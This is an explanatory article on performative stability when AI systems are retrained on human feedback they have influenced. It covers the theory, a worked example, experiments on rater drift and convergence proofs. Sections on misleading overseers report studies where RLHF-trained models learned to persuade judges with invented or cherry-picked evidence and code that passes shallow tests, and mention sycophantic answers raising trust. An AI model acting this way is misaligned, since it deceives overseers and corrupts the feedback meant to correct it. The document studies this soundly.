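# Performative stability when AI systems are retrained on feedback they have influenced

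## What is performative stability in retraining on human feedback?

A machine-learning model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so developers who collect fresh data and retrain get the same model back. The term comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory about predictions that change what they predict. For example, a traffic app that sends drivers to an empty road fills the road, and a bank that charges a supposedly risky borrower more interest makes a default more likely.

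This happens with chatbots and other AI systems because companies repeatedly train them on new ratings of their answers. According to *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), providers often update deployed models on refreshed preference data from user interactions or from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. By the second round, the raters may well have used the system already, and they are rating answers it produced. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which this feedback loop settles and terms for describing the state it settles in. The theory's results are mathematically proven, but its application to human overseers is only a few years old and rests mostly on mathematical models and simulations with artificial raters.

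### The loop, step by step

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that developers have already trained on a large body of text and then on example answers. The repeated version, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. The current system writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
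2. An overseer (a person whose ratings, comparisons or approvals developers use to train or check the system) marks the better answer of each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score. The standard formula puts the chance that an overseer prefers answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ at $1/(1+e^{R(y_1)-R(y_0)})$, where $R$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.
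4. Developers train the system to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.
5. The new system goes into use, its answers go to overseers, and the round begins again.

Developers repeat the process because step 4 undermines step 3. Training against the scores leads the system to write answers unlike those the reward model was fitted on, and the scores are least reliable for such answers. Fresh comparisons on the new answers are meant to fix this.

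The reward model is the part of the loop that predicts what an overseer will think of an answer, and the system acts on that prediction by writing more answers of the kind that score well. So a theory about forecasts can apply to a chatbot even if nobody asks it to forecast anything.

### Two ways a system changes its own feedback

The system can change which answers overseers judge, even if the overseers' standards stay the same. Suppose the answers in the first round are all short, and overseers tend to prefer the slightly longer ones. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, the system learns to write longer answers, and in the next round overseers compare long answers with each other by the same standards. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, in which the current model shapes the comparisons used in its next update.

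How much damage this does depends on the reward model. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that it does none if the model can match the average rating of every kind of output separately and every kind still appears in the data. The best score for each kind is then its average rating, however often it appears. Damage occurs when some kinds of answer drop out of the data, or when the reward model is too simple to fit all of them and becomes less accurate on the rare ones. The second problem is realistic. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a failure in which the system exploits the reward model's errors and retraining reinforces them. In their tests on small neural networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model could not represent true quality. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)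 adds a reason to expect misfit. A reward model has to give each answer a single number, so what it learns depends on which answers were in its data. A model that compares two answers and predicts the winner should depend on this much less, and the difference matters more as rounds accumulate.

The system can also change how an overseer judges a given answer, which the theory calls outcome performativity. Kim and Perdomo (2022) define it in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, using an example from American schools. A district predicts which pupils are unlikely to graduate and gives them extra help. The prediction changes whether a pupil graduates, but not the pupil's past test scores. Each case $x$ comes from a fixed distribution, the model makes a prediction $\hat{y}$, and a yes-or-no outcome then occurs with probability $p^*(x,\hat{y})$. In oversight, $x$ is a prompt together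 with an answer, and the outcome is the overseer's approval. If $p^*$ is the same for every $\hat{y}$, the system has no influence on the verdict.

An overseer normally doesn't see the reward model's score, so $\hat{y}$ has to be read loosely here. The score can influence the overseer only through what the system does with it. For example, someone who has read several hundred confident, neatly formatted answers may start to expect that style and mark down an answer that lacks it.

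*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common assumption in standard practice that, for any prompt, there is a fixed probability that people prefer one answer to another, and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. If outcome performativity is at work, that probability depends on the system. The next section examines evidence on whether it changes in practice, and by how much.

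Both effects have names in general machine learning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses *covariate shift* for a change in which cases arrive, as when a hospital's triage model alters who turns up and when. It uses *concept shift* for a change in how the same cases turn out, as when a warning of likely readmission leads to follow-up care that prevents it. The two are hard to tell apart in the retraining loop. Average ratings can rise because the answers got better or because the raters got used to them, and the ratings alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

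### The definitions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the formal framework. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the deployed model, which for now is the reward model. A data point $z=(x,y)$ consists of a prompt and answer, $x$, and the rating the answer received, $y$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly model $\theta$ predicts that rating, for instance as the squared difference between the model's score and the rating.

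Ordinary machine learning takes the source of the data as given. Here it depends on the model, by way of the *distribution map* $D(\theta)$, the rule that says which outputs and ratings appear once the model with parameters $\theta$ is deployed. Both kinds of influence fit inside it, since $D(\theta)$ covers the answers as well as the verdicts on them. *Performative risk* is the average loss of a model on the data that it brings about itself:

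$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

*Retraining*, or repeated risk minimization, means fitting the next model to the data that the last one gave rise to:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A *performatively stable* point is one that this step returns unchanged:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

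A *performatively optimal* point is the one with the lowest performative risk of all:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The last two formulas differ only in the subscript on $D$. A stable point does at least as well as any other model on the data that it produces itself. An optimal point does at least as well as any other model when each is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce. A model can meet one condition without meeting the other. Stability is also easier to check. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, stability is a property of a single model, so it can be tested by deploying the model, collecting the data, refitting, and seeing whether anything changes. Checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner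 (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data collected there give no reason to doubt the model, though a better one may exist.

These definitions leave out true quality, meaning how good an answer is by the standard overseers are supposed to apply, and this matters for oversight. The loss compares scores only with ratings, so a reward model that predicts corrupted ratings perfectly has as low a risk as one that predicts sound ratings perfectly.

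The other assumption is that the distribution map has no memory. Deploying the same model today or in two years must yield the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before it. This is a strained assumption about people, who remember earlier chatbots. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a version of the theory by Brown and colleagues in which the response builds up over time, but the basic definitions leave this out.

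### Which part of the loop is stable

RLHF trains two models, so a definition of stability must specify which one it applies to. Wolf and colleagues apply it only to the reward model, with parameters $\phi$. $D(\phi)$ then stands for several steps: developers train the system against $\phi$, the system writes answers, and people rate them. The reward model is stable if refitting it after these steps gives $\phi$ again.

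*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) considers stability for reinforcement learning in general, where both the rewards and the environment's behavior depend on the policy, the rule by which the system acts. A policy is stable if it is the best response to the environment it has brought about.

Whether the choice matters depends on where developers start each round of training. If they restart from the same checkpoint, the same reward model produces the same system, apart from chance in training, so a stable reward model implies a stable system. Wolf and colleagues also test continuing from the last round's system. In that case, retraining could produce the same reward model while the system keeps changing, and the system's next answers might then change the reward model. Stability there has to mean that both are unchanged after a full round. If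 overseers also change slowly, the definition should include their state too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines an equilibrium as a generative model and a set of user preferences that leave each other unchanged.

### A worked example

Hardt's paper has a model of outcome performativity simple enough to run by hand. Take one answer and suppose that its average rating is

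$$\text{rating} = q + b \times s$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $s$ is the score that the deployed model gives it, and $b$ is the influence coefficient, the amount by which the rating moves per unit of score. (Hardt writes $\beta$ for it, a letter that the theory also uses for the smoothness of the loss.) Let $q=0.4$ and $b=0.5$. These are numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them on real overseers.

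Before the overseers have encountered the system, they rate the answer 0.4 on average, and the reward model learns to score it 0.4. Once that model is in use, its influence raises the next average rating to $0.4+0.5\times0.4=0.6$. Developers retrain on the new ratings, so the score becomes 0.6, and the cycle repeats.

| Retraining rounds | Score in use | Average rating that follows |
|---|---|---|
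| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| in the limit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The distance to 0.8 halves each time because $b$ is one half. Scores that start above 0.8 also approach it, so a score of 1 leads to 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825. The resting point is the score that equals the rating it causes, so $s=q+bs$ and $s=q/(1-b)=0.4/0.5=0.8$. Convergence here requires $b$ to be between $-1$ and $1$.

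At 0.8 the reward model is right. It predicts a rating of 0.8 and, on average, overseers give 0.8. No test that uses these overseers' ratings would turn up an error. Yet the answer is the same one that drew 0.4 from people the system had not influenced, and half of its present rating is the system's own contribution. (If the scatter of individual ratings is the same at every score, 0.8 is the performatively optimal score as well, so in this case looking for the optimum instead would not help.)

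The influence can also be negative, so that the feedback understates quality. With $b=-0.5$, as if overseers had grown tired of the house style, the score goes from 0.4 to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.25, and settles near 0.27.

Hardt calls the part of the rating that does not depend on the deployed model the *stable signal*. The example assumes this signal equals $q$, which is generous. If overseers had a fixed weakness for flattery before they encountered the system, the signal would include that too.

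### Where the idea comes from

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because a forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it was about. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, also in 1954, gave a partial answer. They showed that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome responds to it without jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani dealt with prices, and Simon with elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a graph that has the prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical, both from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right must meet the diagonal where prediction and outcome are equal. In the example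 above, the line climbs from 0.4 to 0.9 and meets the diagonal at 0.8. The argument shows that such a point exists, but not that repeated forecasting would reach it.

For half a century, machine learning theory mostly assumed that models could not affect the source of their data. An exception was strategic classification, a line of work from the 2010s on people who adjust their details to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who change their payment habits to improve their credit scores. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues treated this as a special case of a broader problem and introduced the terms stable and optimal in their present sense. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise", which do something by being spoken. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that, unlike in the economists' version of the problem, a machine-learning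 model may be unable to predict perfectly even when its predictions are kept private, which is what allows stable and optimal points to differ.

Later work considered human feedback. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to model a closely related problem, in which the AI system can change people's reward functions. It compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be impractically cautious. In 2025, Wolf and colleagues made the link to performative prediction explicit in an appendix that treats repeated RLHF as a simulated case of it. However, they use a large fixed reward model in place of human overseers, and Gauthier and colleagues likewise assume a fixed true utility. In both set-ups, the system can change which answers are judged but not how they are judged. Wei and colleagues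 let preferences drift toward what the model produces, but they have no reward model and instead add the outputs that users pick directly to the next round's training data.

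## Do AI systems change the feedback people give them?

Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments that bear on how large the influence coefficient is for real overseers. Few of these researchers had retraining in mind, and they mostly measured how a single period of exposure changes people's judgments.

Suppose overseers approve 60 percent of a system's answers in one round and 70 percent in the next, although the answers are no better. The overseers' standard may have changed, so that they would now approve more of the old answers too. Or their standard may be the same, but the new answers mislead them because the faults are harder to spot. Or the overseers may have no settled view and make up their ratings on the spot, so that the total depends on chance, wording or layout.

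Only a moved standard is outcome performativity. If the new answers mislead overseers, any given answer would still get its old rating, and if the ratings are noise, the system may have had no effect at all. Two extra checks can help to tell these cases apart:

| What has happened | Overseers rate an old answer again | An expert with plenty of time checks the new answers |
|---|---|---|
| The standard has moved | The average rating shifts | The result can go either way |
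| The new answers mislead overseers | The average stays put | More of the approved answers turn out to be wrong |
| The ratings are noisy or made up | Individual ratings scatter | Approval was a poor guide in both rounds |

### When the standard moves

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labeled groups "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

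Another 50 people did the task 150 times alone and then 300 times alongside the classifier. On each of those 300 trials they answered before they saw the classifier's answer, so they can't simply have copied it. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time when alone, but their first answers alongside the classifier were "more sad" 56.3 percent of the time, and 61.4 percent in the last of six blocks. They had picked up the classifier's bias toward "more sad" and were applying it to new faces.

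A similar group that worked with human partners showed no significant shift (50.6 to 51.5 percent). The human partners leaned less than the classifier did, at 55 percent, which explains part of the difference. People who thought the classifier was another person still drifted toward it, but less than those who knew it was a classifier.

The second experiment shows that influence can improve people's judgments as well as worsen them. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Thirty trials with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their own overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. Thirty trials with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Asking overseers whether a system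 has influenced them is therefore unlikely to show whether it has.

In the third, people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They then saw images from the generator Stable Diffusion, in which 85 percent of financial managers were white men, and chose again. They picked the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the images and 38 percent afterward. A control group that saw pictures of fractals showed no significant change.

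These are the best-controlled results on shifts in people's standards, but the experiments differ considerably from RLHF. No participants rated a chatbot's answers. Glickman and Sharot also did not retrain the classifier on the second group's judgments, so the feedback loop ran only once, and they did not test how long the shift lasts.

Evidence on chatbots is harder to interpret. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2026 that flattering answers led users to trust, prefer and depend on AI models more. Growing trust could raise later ratings. But if people already liked flattery, their preference for flattering models is part of the stable signal and not an effect of the system. Field data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers, suggest that standards are rising.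 The section on fixed reference sets discusses these data.

Overseers may also change a verdict because their view of what the system can do has changed. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated driving in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The researchers reasoned that someone who expects a clumsy driver should prefer the cautious clip, because a clumsy driver that copies the fast one may hit somebody.

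Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers analyzed 46 from each group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). A delta of 0.31 means that, in random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes is the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result is weak evidence for the size of the effect, though it does suggest that one exists.

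People judged the same pair of clips differently, so the theory counts their ratings as having changed, even though what they want from a car presumably did not. Dandekar and colleagues argue that overseers should take ability into account, and their simulations mostly support this. When an agent in a small grid world made a random move half the time, training on preferences that assumed a flawless agent gave an average return of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for preferences that assumed the agent's actual rate of random moves. So if overseers revise their ratings as a system improves, some of that change is probably worth keeping.

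### When annotators see the system's answer first

In a growing number of workflows, people check labels that an AI has already filled in. Unlike a reward model's score, which people don't see, these labels can directly influence their judgments.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 annotators tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. A control group worked alone. The others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, which appeared in plain text, with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen, depending on the group. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

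The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and annotators adopted them often enough to change the distribution of tags significantly. When the researchers used the assisted tags as the answer key for the language models, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. The worked example had the same circularity.

Identifying themes in a conversation is partly a matter of interpretation, and there were no expert labels for comparison, so the tags could have become better or worse. Each annotator also worked in only one condition, and nobody checked whether people returned to their old habits after the suggestions were removed. Without that check, we can't tell whether their standards had changed.

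*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task with right answers, in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to control the errors. Participants corrected 82 percent of misspelled numbers and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of conceptual errors, which required an understanding of the reporting rules. If developers trained on these reviews, most of the conceptual errors would be treated as correct.

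People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Neither did starting with three correct or three incorrect figures, so people did not seem to form a lasting impression of the supposed AI that quickly. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but this difference disappeared in a regression with controls.

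The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it measures what makes people more or less likely to accept an AI's label, but not how much the label changed their answers. Each figure was right or wrong by fixed rules, so participants who missed errors were closer to being misled than to changing their standards.

### When wrong answers become harder to catch

The best-known evidence that training can mislead overseers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Each had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. They had 35 people judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

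On the question-answering task, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, approval rose by 9.4 points after RLHF while correctness barely changed. Judges' error rate rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. On programming, their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The judges reported that some answers used invented or cherry-picked evidence, and that some programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests the judges tried.

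Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model was not given the story the questions were about, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The system was given a story cut so short that the right answer could not be worked out in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Under those conditions, the system could learn little except how to persuade.

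Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model with a longer memory, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the text again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as its reward went up. They tested only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model and did not repeat the human study.

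Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real overseers can't check a long document in a few minutes. The second point is reasonable, but their own judges had the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Limits on supervision also don't explain why the system got a truncated story.

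The human results still show that people short of time accept more wrong answers once training has optimized those answers to sound right, but these results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers by default. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they accept that training on *users'* feedback has led to manipulation in practice, which a later section covers.

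More recent work fits the idea that overseers rely on appearances. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations when judging language models' answers, and described the burden of checking as overwhelming. If training leads a model to exploit a fixed bias towards citations, its feedback can improve without any change in the overseers.

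### When ratings are noisy or made up on the spot

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, studied something close to a real retraining loop. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same in both waves. Between the waves, they fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second wave.

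Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10, but ratings of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. After the team subtracted each person's shift on the unchanged idea, the gain disappeared (−0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.77 to 0.45).

The 0.44 shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so the evidence for drifting judgment is weaker than the title suggests. Individual ratings varied a great deal. Test–retest reliability was 0.59 (1 would mean that everyone repeated their earlier rating exactly), and the typical measurement error was 1.6 points. The weight that researchers gave to qualities such as clarity and originality did not change significantly. No group went without the AI ideas, so even a definite shift could have come from familiarity with the form or from something the researchers had read in the meantime. The study mainly shows that the ratings were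 noisy and that developers can easily mistake such noise for improvement.

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to make this point in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other people weigh real considerations but form their answers on the spot, so wording and order affect what they say. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two public datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining ratings aren't necessarily more valid, since a rater can consistently misread "helpful"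 as "informative".

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. People did not object in 91 percent of these trials, and many justified the answer they had rejected. They could not see the two answers side by side while explaining, so poor memory for unfamiliar text accounts for some of this, and the 91 percent figure does not measure the share of ratings that are arbitrary. Still, few of these people can have held a firm view.

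Purely random noise averages out over many raters, but noise can also make a slight lean worse. Glickman and Sharot retrained their classifier on accurate labels with a 3-point lean toward "more sad", and it reproduced the 3 points. When they gave it random labels with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time, because the majority answer is the best single guess when there is nothing else to learn from. A reward model that reports probabilities doesn't have to do this, though a system trained to maximize the score may still give the majority answer every time.

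Wu found that label noise can also be hard to notice. Flipping 16 percent of the labels halved the margin by which a small reward model separated better answers from worse ones. Halving it for a larger model took 33 percent. But flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy, the measure developers usually check, by less than one percentage point.

### How large is the influence coefficient?

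Only Glickman and Sharot report both how far an AI system leaned and how far people's own judgments moved, so only their experiments allow even a rough estimate. Dividing the second by the first gives:

| Experiment | AI's lean (points) | Shift in people's own answers (points) | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, average of 300 trials | 15.3 | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| Faces, last 50 trials | 15.3 | 11.5 | 0.75 |
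| Dots, 30 trials | 25.0 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Dots, follow-up over five blocks | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

By the formula from the worked example, a score would settle about 9 percent above true quality if $b$ is 0.08, and at four times true quality if $b$ is 0.75. That range is too wide to tell developers much, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to chatbots. It comes from judgments of faces and dots, where people had little information to rely on. The shift in those judgments was also a general tendency that people carried to new cases, whereas $b$ in the example is how much one answer's rating responds to that answer's own score.

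The estimates suggest that $b$ is not constant. In the faces experiment it rose from about 0.05 in the first 50 trials to 0.75 in the last 50, so the classifier influenced people more the longer they worked with it. This does not fit well with a memoryless distribution map.

The other studies lack the data needed to estimate $b$ or have data of a different kind. Cliff's delta from the driving study can't be converted into $b$, because that study had no score that could influence the ratings. The design that Schroeder and colleagues used could yield a coefficient for visible suggestions, equal to the difference in how often people apply a tag with and without the prompt. That coefficient would not apply to a reward model whose scores overseers never see.

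Hardt shows how developers could measure $b$ in a real loop from three successive models. Dividing the second change in the scores by the first gives $b$, which is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 in the worked example. This requires $b$ and the stable signal to stay constant between rounds. If overseers' standards drift for some other reason, or if influence builds up with exposure, the ratio no longer isolates $b$.

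Zhang and colleagues nearly had the data to estimate whether the influence would grow, level off or reverse over many rounds of retraining. They started with one evaluator, fitted a second to the first wave of ratings, and could have fitted a third to the second wave. But with a typical error of 1.6 points in each person's rating, the ratio of the two small changes from one evaluator to the next would have been mostly noise. The other studies measured a single exposure, usually in one sitting, so they can't show how the influence would change with repeated retraining.

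## When does repeated retraining settle?

For idealized retraining loops, computer scientists have worked out mathematically whether the ratings and the model stop changing after many rounds. Their proofs assume a limit on how much the deployed model can change the data. The accompanying simulations use artificial loan applicants, so they are not evidence that the proofs' assumptions hold for people who rate chatbots.

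### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved the central result in 2020. It has three conditions:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, meaning that $W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ for any two models. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one data set into the other. If two reward models lead overseers to rate the same answers 0.1 apart, the distance is at most 0.1.
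- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient, the slope that training follows downhill, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data point.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex. For every data point, it curves upward at least as much as the parabola $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$ in every direction, so it has one lowest point and no flat stretches.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model.

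The proof follows two models, θ and θ′, through one round. Developers deploy each model, collect the data and refit, which gives the models G(θ) and G(θ′).

1. By sensitivity, the two data sets are at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ apart.
2. G(θ′) is the best fit to the data from θ′, so the average loss on those data has zero slope there. On the data from θ, the slope at the same point can be as large as $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ but no larger, because smoothness limits how much the slope changes when the data move.
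3. The loss on the data from θ has curvature of at least γ. Where its slope is small, its lowest point must be close by, at most the slope divided by γ away. That lowest point is G(θ).

Together these steps give

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

(If the parameters are confined to a range and the best fit lies on its edge, the slope there need not be zero, but an inequality takes its place and the result is the same.)

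When ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one model unchanged. Taking θ′ to be that model shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

In the earlier worked example, where the average rating was $q+b\times s$, the loss is the squared difference between score and rating. For that loss β equals γ, so ρ is the absolute value of b. With b = 0.5, the distance to the stable score of 0.8 halved with each retraining, which is exactly the rate the theorem guarantees. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the general guarantee cannot be improved without stronger assumptions, because on some problems retraining converges no faster than the guaranteed rate.

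Perdomo and colleagues also show that $\ln(100)/(1-\rho)$ rounds are enough to reduce the distance to the stable point to 1 percent of its starting value. When ρ is 0.5, this rounds up to 10 rounds, but multiplying the distance by ρ each round shows that 7 are enough.

| ρ | Rounds to reach 1% of the starting distance | Rounds by the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
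| 0.9 | 44 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 461 |

Each round includes deploying a system and collecting fresh ratings. If a round takes a month, a loop with ρ = 0.9 needs nearly four years to settle, and overseers' habits would have to stay the same throughout.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Perdomo and colleagues showed by counterexample that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing.

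In the worked example, strong influence can keep retraining from settling. With q = 0.4 and b = 1, each round adds 0.4 to the score, so no stable point exists. With b = 1.5, there is a stable point at −0.8, but retraining moves the score away from it: 0.4, 1.0, 1.9, 3.25 and so on. Real rating scales have a maximum, however. If ratings can't exceed 1, the same loop settles at 1 after one round, and the reward model correctly predicts a perfect rating for a mediocre answer. A loop that breaks the condition can therefore still settle, possibly at a bad outcome.

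Without strong convexity, retraining may never settle, even when the model's influence on the data is tiny. In one counterexample, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes every data point y equal εθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so when y isn't 0 its lowest point is at one end of the range. If the deployed θ is slightly above 0, y is positive and the best fit is −1. That makes y negative, and the best fit becomes 1. The model keeps flipping between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, although 0 is a stable point. The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a kink. A small change in the data moves its lowest point a long way, and retraining flips forever between 2 and −1/(2ε).

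Guaranteeing that a stable point exists requires much weaker conditions than guaranteeing that retraining reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters lie in a bounded range and the distribution map is ε-sensitive for some ε, however large.

That guarantee fails if a small change in the model can cause an abrupt change in the data. Suppose a model predicts the probability that an answer will be sound after review, and overseers see this score. If the score is at most 0.5, they check carefully and fix every fault, so the recorded outcome is 1. If it is above 0.5, they check less carefully and miss faults, so the recorded outcome is 0. A model that starts at 0 is therefore retrained to 1, then back to 0, and so on forever. No score equals the outcome it causes. Perdomo and colleagues gave this example in abstract form,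 without the overseers.

The direction of the jump matters. If relaxed overseers approve more of what they see, a high score leads to a high rating, and retraining settles immediately at 0 or 1, depending on which side of the threshold it started.

Thresholds are common wherever people act on a score. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite data from public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils with predicted scores below a cutoff get extra help, and pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

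In less extreme cases, retraining often settles even when the theorem's condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on 18,357 loan records while applicants adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. Retraining by single gradient steps also settled when reactions were weak, though none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that method.

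### Small steps and limited data

The theorem assumes that developers find the exact best fit in every round, but they usually stop earlier. Perdomo and colleagues also proved convergence for the opposite extreme, one gradient step per deployment, but under a stricter limit on influence. Even for very small steps, ε has to be below γ/(β+γ). When β equals γ, this limit is 0.5, compared with 1 for exact fitting. They left open whether the stricter limit is necessary or comes from their method of proof.

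In the worked example, retraining in small steps settles whenever full retraining does, and sometimes when full retraining doesn't. Suppose b = −1.5, so that overseers turn strongly against whatever the model scores highly. Full retraining then overshoots by more each time. If developers move the score only halfway toward the new average rating, the score goes 0.4, 0.1, 0.175, 0.156 and settles at 0.16. Half steps don't help when b is 1 or more, because the score then keeps moving in the same direction.

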